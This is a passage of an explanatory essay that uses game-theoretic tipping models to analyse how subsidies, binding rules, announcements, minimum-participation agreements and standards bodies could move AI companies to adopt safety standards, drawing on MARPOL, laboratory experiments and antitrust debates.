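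Microsoft has also begun to ask some of its AI suppliers for the certificate. This resembles the spread of ISO 14001 through exports. Both are limited as evidence for two stable levels of adoption, because buyers may influence suppliers without suppliers influencing buyers.

A count of certificates would not show how close an industry is to its tipping share, because the share depends on which firms are included. A thousand certificates would be 1% of 100,000 firms that use AI in some way, but half of 2,000 firms that sell AI to hospitals and banks. The 50% figure matters more to a firm whose competitors are in the smaller group. Surveys of firms' motives can also be ambiguous. "Customers ask for it" could mean that customers have always wanted an audit, which belongs in the private term h, or that they began to ask after competitors were certified, which is peer influence. To separate the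 two, researchers could ask whether the firm would drop its certificate if its competitors dropped theirs.

### Signing and doing

All these sequences record promises, documents or formal arrangements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores 16 companies on how well their conduct matched the commitments that the White House collected from 2023 onwards. The average score was a little over 50%, and the best, OpenAI's, was 83%. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

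The scores are based on public information, so a company that protects its models well without disclosing it also gets zero. That could explain part of the result for security, where secrecy is sensible. But customers and rivals see the same public information. If outsiders can't tell careful signatories from careless ones, peer influence can reward companies for signing even when they are careless.

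*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores range from 8% to 35%, but a company that copied the best practices found across these frameworks would reach 52%. Companies seem to have followed each other much more in having a framework than in what they put in it.

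In a 2026 model of a "partial adoption trap", firms can adopt a standard fully, adopt it nominally or stay out. To add nominal adoption to the running example, suppose that following the standard properly costs $400,000, while producing only the documents costs $100,000. The work itself is worth $80,000 to the average firm, which therefore still loses $320,000 by adopting fully if no rival adopts. Nobody inspects, so a nominal adopter counts as an adopter and gains as much from its rivals' adoption as a full adopter does, up to $600,000, but it misses the benefit of doing the work.

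The industry can still be stuck at 5% adoption. But once 17% of firms appear to follow the standard, every firm gains by producing the documents, and apparent adoption rises to 100%. Only the 10% of firms that value the work itself at more than the extra $300,000 do it properly.

| | Apparent adoption | Real adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Low level | 5% | 5% |
| High level without nominal adoption | 90% | 90% |
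| High level with nominal adoption | 100% | 10% |

Nominal adoption lowers the tipping share from 60% to 17%, but tipping the industry then achieves almost nothing. Someone counting published frameworks or signatures would still see a complete success. Stronger peer influence doesn't change the 10%, because it raises the reward for looking like an adopter and the reward for being one by the same amount.

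Inspection restores the original high level if it catches enough nominal adopters. At 90% adoption, a firm gains $540,000 from its rivals' adoption. If a firm loses that gain when caught, producing only the documents stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 81%. If being caught costs another $540,000, perhaps in lost contracts, a 41% chance is enough.

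## What push moves an industry to the safe standard, how large, and on whom?

An industry stuck at low adoption needs a *push*, which is a payment, rule, announcement or binding commitment that carries adoption past the tipping share. In the running example, adoption is stuck at 5%, the tipping share is 60% and the high equilibrium is 90%. A government could move this industry by paying each adopter a little over $61,500 until adoption passes 60%, by binding 13% of firms to the standard, or by convincing firms that more than 60% of them will adopt it.

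### Paying adopters

If a government pays a fixed amount per round to every firm that follows the standard, a small payment only raises the low equilibrium. At $60,000, adoption rises from 5% and settles at 18%.

To do more, the payment has to remove the low equilibrium. By the earlier formula, when βJ = 1.5, two stable levels exist only while βh is between -0.2075 and 0.2075. The example starts at -0.1, so βh has to rise by more than 0.3075. A firm's gain from adopting contains 2h, so the payment must exceed twice this increase, which is 0.615 units or $61,500. This is 0.34σ, where σ is the standard deviation of willingness to pay.

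The payment must also last until adoption passes 60%. The table assumes that firms respond to the last observed adoption share and that the government pays every adopter, including those that would have adopted anyway.

| Payment per adopter per round | Rounds until adoption passes 60% | Total cost per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | Never | Continues indefinitely |
| $70,000 | 17 | $35 million |
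| $100,000 | 6 | $21 million |
| $150,000 | 3 | $18 million |
| $200,000 | 2 | $19 million |
| $340,000 | 1 | $21 million |

The smallest payment that works, $70,000, costs the most in total because adoption rises slowly for more than ten rounds while the government pays every adopter. If the payments stop after 16 rounds, when adoption is 58%, adoption falls back to 5% and the $30 million already spent is wasted. One more round of payments raises adoption to 73%, and it then rises to 90% without further payment.

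Adoption then stays near 90% because of hysteresis. The government had to pay more than $61,500 per adopter to reach that level, but it can now stop paying unless the cost of the standard later rises by $21,500 or more.

### Binding some firms

A law or an irrevocable contract can instead oblige some firms to follow the standard whatever the others do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, work out how many such members a group needs. Their subject is AI agents that copy each other's opinions, but they use the same equation. If z is the number of bound firms for each unbound one, an equilibrium in Brock and Durlauf's notation satisfies

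m = tanh(βh + βJm) + z(1 - m),

where m is the average choice of all firms, bound and unbound. The low equilibrium disappears when the curve on the right just touches the diagonal, which requires βJ(1 - tanh²(βh + βJm)) = 1 + z. Solving the two equations for the running example gives z = 0.154, so the bound firms are 0.154/1.154, or 13.4%, of the industry.

When the government binds 13.4% of firms, 26% of the unbound firms adopt as well, which brings total adoption to 36%. If it binds slightly more, adoption rises slowly until it settles at 92%. With 15% of firms bound, adoption takes 20 rounds to pass the tipping share, and with 20% bound, it takes eight.

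If all firms are free to leave, they must expect 60% adoption for the industry to move to the safe standard. If some firms can be bound to the standard, binding 13% is enough for the rest to follow in stages. If the same 13% adopted voluntarily and could drop out, most of them would, and adoption would return to 5%. Once total adoption has passed 60%, the government can release the bound firms.

### Changing what firms expect

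An announcement can raise adoption without money or law by changing what firms expect. If every firm comes to expect 65% adoption, 67% adopt, and the share keeps rising. If they expect 55%, only 52% adopt, and the share starts to fall. The safest forecast to announce is 90%, because if firms believe it, exactly 90% will adopt.

An announcement that adoption will be high can move the industry to the safe standard only if many firms believe it. Suppose those that believe it expect 90% adoption and the rest still expect 5%. Adoption then passes the tipping share only if at least 65% of firms believe the announcement. If only half do, adoption jumps to 48% and then collapses, and the next announcement will probably convince fewer firms.

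Each push can be smaller when pushes are combined. A $50,000 payment fails by itself, but while it lasts it lowers the tipping share from 60% to 34%. An announcement then only has to convince firms that a little over a third of them will adopt. The payment must continue until adoption passes 60%, because the tipping share returns to 60% when the payment stops.

### When there is only one equilibrium

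A temporary push has no lasting benefit if peer influence is below the threshold. With βJ = 0.8 and βh = -0.1, the only equilibrium is 30% adoption. A payment of $100,000 per adopter raises adoption to 88%, but when the payment ends, adoption falls to 50% within four rounds and 33% within ten.

A strong response to a payment is therefore no evidence that the effect will last. The government could test this by suspending the payment once adoption is high and seeing whether firms drop the standard. A permanent payment may still be worthwhile, as it might have been for the banks' electronic payments, but the government has to keep budgeting for it.

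### Which firms to bind and which to pay

The 13% figure applies to firms chosen at random. If differences between firms are permanent, the number depends heavily on which firms the rule covers.

| Firms that the rule binds | Share needed to remove the low equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The most willing | 60% |
| A random selection | 13% |
| The least willing | 10% |

Requiring the most willing firms to adopt the standard hardly helps, because they would be the first to join anyway. If the rule covers the most willing 13%, adoption rises to 13% and stays there. A rule that covers reluctant firms instead adds adopters that would otherwise join last or never, and the willing firms then join voluntarily.

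Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *The Promise and the Peril of Using Social Influence to Reverse Harmful Traditions*. They modelled efforts to end practices such as female genital cutting, in which people who abandon the practice may influence others to follow. In their models, working with a representative sample influenced everyone else more reliably than starting with people already inclined to give up the practice, as programmes often do.

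They also found that ordinary differences between people can severely limit this influence. In the running example, if the spread between firms is twice as large, binding a random 13% of them raises adoption from 40% to 63%. That increase is still larger than the share of firms bound, but adoption returns to 40% when the rule ends because there is no second stable level.

Payments differ from rules because more reluctant firms cost more to persuade. The cheapest to persuade are those that already find adoption almost worthwhile. Ilya Segal's *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003) analyses "divide-and-conquer" offers, in which the payer puts the firms in order and offers each one just enough to make joining worthwhile even if only the firms ahead of it join.

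Suppose six identical average firms would each lose $320,000 by adopting alone, and that adopting becomes worth $120,000 more to a firm for each rival that also adopts. The payer offers $320,000 to the first firm, $200,000 to the second and $80,000 to the third, plus a token amount to each. The other three then gain by adopting without payment. The total is about $600,000, compared with $1.92 million to pay all six enough to adopt alone.

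The saving is even larger in a big industry with permanent differences. A payer who knew every firm's willingness to pay could start with the most willing firm that had not yet adopted and work down until adoption passed 60%. It would pay 55 of every hundred firms an average of $39,000 for one round, and none more than $61,500, for a total of about $2.1 million. The uniform payments in the table above would total at least $18 million.

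No government has that information. Firms would exaggerate their reluctance to adopt so that they would be offered more, and those that had already adopted might threaten to abandon the standard. The scheme also treats identical firms differently, which would be hard to defend if the first firm paid were a large developer and the last a start-up.

Firms also differ in how much their adoption affects others. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal (2003) studied this in *Interdependent Security*. One of their examples was the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, where investigators concluded that the suitcase with the bomb came from another airline. An airline that inspects its own passengers' bags is still exposed to bags transferred from careless airlines, so inspection is worth more to it when other airlines inspect too. In later work, Heal and Kunreuther looked for a *tipping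 set*, a group of firms whose investment is enough to make all the others invest.

Market shares can illustrate such a set. Suppose customers pay attention to the size of the firms that follow a standard, and that one of six firms has 40% of the market and the others have 12% each. All have average circumstances, so each adopts once firms with 53% of its rivals' combined share have adopted. The leader alone is not enough, because it has only 45% of the combined share of each small firm's rivals. Adding any one small firm raises this to 59% for the remaining firms, which is enough. Without the leader, it takes three small firms. They have 60% of the combined share of the leader's rivals, so the leader adopts and the last two firms follow.

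### Agreements that wait for enough members

A firm that would gain from high adoption may still refuse to go first, because it could lose out if the others don't follow. An agreement can remove that risk by binding its signatories only once a minimum number have signed.

The minimum has to be neither too low nor too high. Consider firms that sign only if they would gain even if participation were exactly at the minimum:

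| Minimum participation | Share of firms willing to sign | Agreement takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | No |
| 75% | 79% | Yes |
| 95% | 92% | No |
| 100% | 94% | No |

In the example, any minimum between the tipping share (60%) and the high equilibrium (90%) works. These are the limits because the agreement takes effect only where the share of firms willing to adopt is above the share required. Less cautious firms might sign an agreement with a 50% minimum if they expected many more to join.

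A promise that takes effect only if every rival adopts the standard, like Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, gives each firm a veto. That condition may be reasonable when one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, but a promise that took effect once, say, four of five rivals had adopted the standard would be more likely to lead other firms to adopt it in turn.

Such an agreement also works differently in a prisoner's dilemma, where a firm has a reason to sign only if its signature might bring the total up to the minimum.

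### How oil tankers changed

A tanker that has unloaded its oil is unstable in heavy seas, so it takes on water as ballast. USC Dornsife's *Who Calls the Shots on Ships' Pollution?* explains that if the water goes into the cargo tanks, it mixes with leftover oil, and the ship has to discharge the mixture before loading again. For decades these discharges were the main source of oil pollution at sea.

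Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, describe how governments tried to reduce oil discharges from tankers. For more than fifty years, governments tried to limit discharges directly, which was cheaper in theory, but hardly anyone could monitor a ship in mid-ocean. In the 1970s they turned to an equipment standard in the MARPOL treaty, which required new tankers to carry ballast in separate tanks. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but an inspector in port could see whether a ship had them.

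Ports could then turn away tankers without the equipment. A tanker is more valuable the more ports it can enter, so each country that enforced the standard gave owners everywhere another reason to meet it. Once most new ships had separate tanks, other countries lost little by requiring them too. Barrett and Dannenberg report that virtually all tankers now comply.

The first bans may have mattered most. If a ship calls at five randomly chosen ports on each voyage and 30% of ports turn it away, it can complete only 17% of its voyages (0.7⁵). Peer influence of this kind rises steeply when adoption is low, so the tipping share can be well below one half.

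MARPOL also had a minimum participation rule. It could take effect only after at least 15 countries with half the world's merchant tonnage between them had joined, and it took effect in 1983. Because the rule counted tonnage, the countries with the largest fleets had the most influence over whether the treaty took effect, much like the leader in the market-share example.

Governments created much of the peer influence themselves by choosing a standard that ports could check, so the treaty did more than move the industry between two equilibria that already existed. The treaty was also compulsory for ships from member countries, so adoption was not purely voluntary. No experiment can show how much of the change came from port bans and how much from public anger over tanker accidents.

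A tanker is the same ship in every port, so its owner builds it for the strictest one. The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because a developer can withhold a model from a strict market or sell a different version there. A local rule spreads most easily when it covers something the developer cannot vary by market, such as how it secures the files of a trained model.

Trade restrictions don't guarantee success either. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a shared goal creates at best a coordination game, in which players may still end up at the worse equilibrium.

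### What happens in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment tested whether people would choose a game with a tipping point. Groups of five students at the University of Magdeburg voted on which of two games to play, then played it for five rounds. They repeated this four times. In each round, every player decided whether to contribute to the group.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 10 tokens if all five contributed and 5 if nobody did, but a player always earned more by not contributing. In the tipping game, a player earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did, but each player earned only 8 tokens if all five contributed. The lower payoff represented the extra cost of a standard like MARPOL's.

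All 20 groups began with the prisoner's dilemma, and ten never left it. Contributions there fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. The groups that switched to the tipping game reached full contribution by the end of every phase in which they played it. When the tipping game also offered 10 tokens, all 20 groups had switched to it by the second vote.

By voting publicly for the tipping game, players seem to have shown that they intended to contribute. In another version of the experiment, players had to try the 8-token tipping game before any vote. Five of 20 groups failed to coordinate, and none of them ever voted to play it again. A failed push can therefore make the next one harder. The perfect coordination is probably more than an industry could expect, however, because group members had no lasting differences in what they gained and everyone knew the exact payoffs.

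In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could change a group's convention. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a face in a photograph. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced a minority that always used a different one. Minorities of about 25% or more won over most of the group, and smaller ones failed. In one case, a successful minority had only one more member than a failed one.

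The payoffs in this game came almost entirely from matching others. With no private preference (h = 0), Brock and Durlauf's equation gives a threshold of 25% if βJ is about 3.1, twice the running example's value. Stronger peer influence makes the old convention harder to overturn and the new one easier to keep. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports that estimates from theory and experiments usually fall between 20% and 30%. The running example's 13% is below that range, and it would be unwise to treat either figure as a constant.

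In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied groups whose initial convention gradually became worse for them. Participants had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for differing from others. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the convention in 96% of cases. Many groups kept the harmful convention even when members could choose the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping everyone see that change would benefit the group got most groups to switch.

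That success rate shows that threshold models can work when the researchers set the payoffs, but nobody has measured the payoffs for AI firms, so it doesn't show that anybody could predict their behaviour.

### Laws and purchasing conditions

By late 2026, California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act already bound some AI developers and left others free to follow.

Many of the firms bound by California's law had published safety frameworks before it required them to. They were among the more willing firms, so binding them adds few new adopters. The law can still stop them from dropping their frameworks, which matters if one developer dropping its framework would otherwise give its rivals a reason to drop theirs.

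Laws can also make a standard easier to follow elsewhere. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. A developer that has done this work for one jurisdiction can reuse much of it in the next. But OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that the law does not require.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a more demanding practice, making developers embed outside evaluators in their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. As with the hockey players, support for a rule that also binds rivals doesn't show whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

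Buyers and insurers can provide a push without new legislation. If a government buys AI services only from certified suppliers, certification gives a firm a chance to win those contracts. A 10% chance each round of winning a contract that earns $700,000 in profit is worth $70,000 a round, just above the payment needed in the example. Insurers can also reward certification with a discount, which can pay for itself if certified firms make fewer claims.

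Buyers rarely announce an end date for these purchasing conditions, so a slow rise in adoption over 17 rounds is less of a problem. But the firms that supply governments and hospitals often find certification worthwhile already, while a developer of consumer apps may never bid for a public contract. A broad requirement that reaches some reluctant suppliers would do more to raise adoption than a demanding one aimed at the most careful suppliers.

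### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027 and tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that the companies have not said how it would enforce them.

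They first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. An AI developer that dislikes the rules could stay out, whereas most brokers that deal with the public cannot, because American law requires them to belong to FINRA.

The new body would therefore depend on peer influence. If there are six frontier developers and three join, each of the others will have 60% of its rivals in the body. A firm drawn at random from the running example would then have a 60% chance of joining, so the chance that all three stay out would be only 6%. But the founders are presumably the developers most willing to join, which makes the remaining ones more reluctant than average. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump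 against the idea.

Publicly certifying auditors may be the body's most useful task. It would let developers and their customers see who was following the standard, which would strengthen peer influence and make it harder for a developer to adopt the standard in name only.

### Antitrust limits

Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, which affects the choice of push. Within a week of Amodei's September call for a slower pace and his rivals' favourable replies, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers argue a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

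If the plaintiffs are right that such statements amount to an agreement, the easiest push, a public announcement, becomes legally dangerous. Announcements work because each firm learns what the others will do, and the plaintiffs treat public statements of that kind as evidence of collusion. Companies might then say less about their plans, which would give each of them less reason to expect high adoption.

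Amodei had asked the government to at least enable such discussions. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for regulation, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

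An antitrust exemption may not be necessary for most safety standards. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. Several preferred agency guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan.

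One of them doubted that regulators are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. The doubt rests on a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

An agreement on how to test models therefore carries much less legal risk than one on when to release them. A government could lower the risk further by running the agreement itself. It could ask each developer separately what minimum participation that developer would accept, then publish a minimum that enough of them could meet, so the developers would not have to negotiate with each other.

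### Weak standards and protected incumbents

Hysteresis preserves a bad standard as well as a good one. Suppose 90% of firms follow a weak standard, and a stricter one would be worth $200,000 more to the average firm if both had the same number of followers. An average firm that switches alone gains that $200,000 but loses the $540,000 it gets from its rivals' adoption of the weak standard, so no average firm switches.

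The stricter standard spreads far more easily if it also counts as meeting the weak one, because a firm that switches then keeps the $540,000. Standard-setters can also specify results instead of methods. Barrett and Dannenberg contrast MARPOL, which required a particular design, with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which limited harmful chemicals and left firms to find substitutes. Results are harder to specify for AI because nobody has a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

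A standard can also be weak because nothing happens when a firm fails it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies have to fix what evaluators find. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, such a standard could spread without improving safety. That is a reason to test a standard in a few firms before paying or requiring many others to follow it.

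The firms that write a standard may also design it to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A Chamber of Commerce expert said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

The earlier example of large and small firms shows how this could happen even if the standard is useful. Large firms lose $170,000 by adopting alone, and small ones lose $470,000. Suppose all the large firms adopt, so that half the industry follows the standard, and peer influence works entirely by making customers distrust firms that haven't adopted. Each large firm is then $170,000 worse off than before. Each small firm loses $300,000 by staying out and would lose $470,000 by adopting. The large firms might accept their loss if adopting drove enough of their competitors out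 of business.

A government can reduce this danger by paying part of small firms' fixed costs, or by applying the standard only to models above a certain risk level. In the example, when half the industry follows the standard, small firms adopt it if the government pays each a little over $170,000. Once more than 78% of all firms have adopted, the rest gain by adopting too, and the payments can end.
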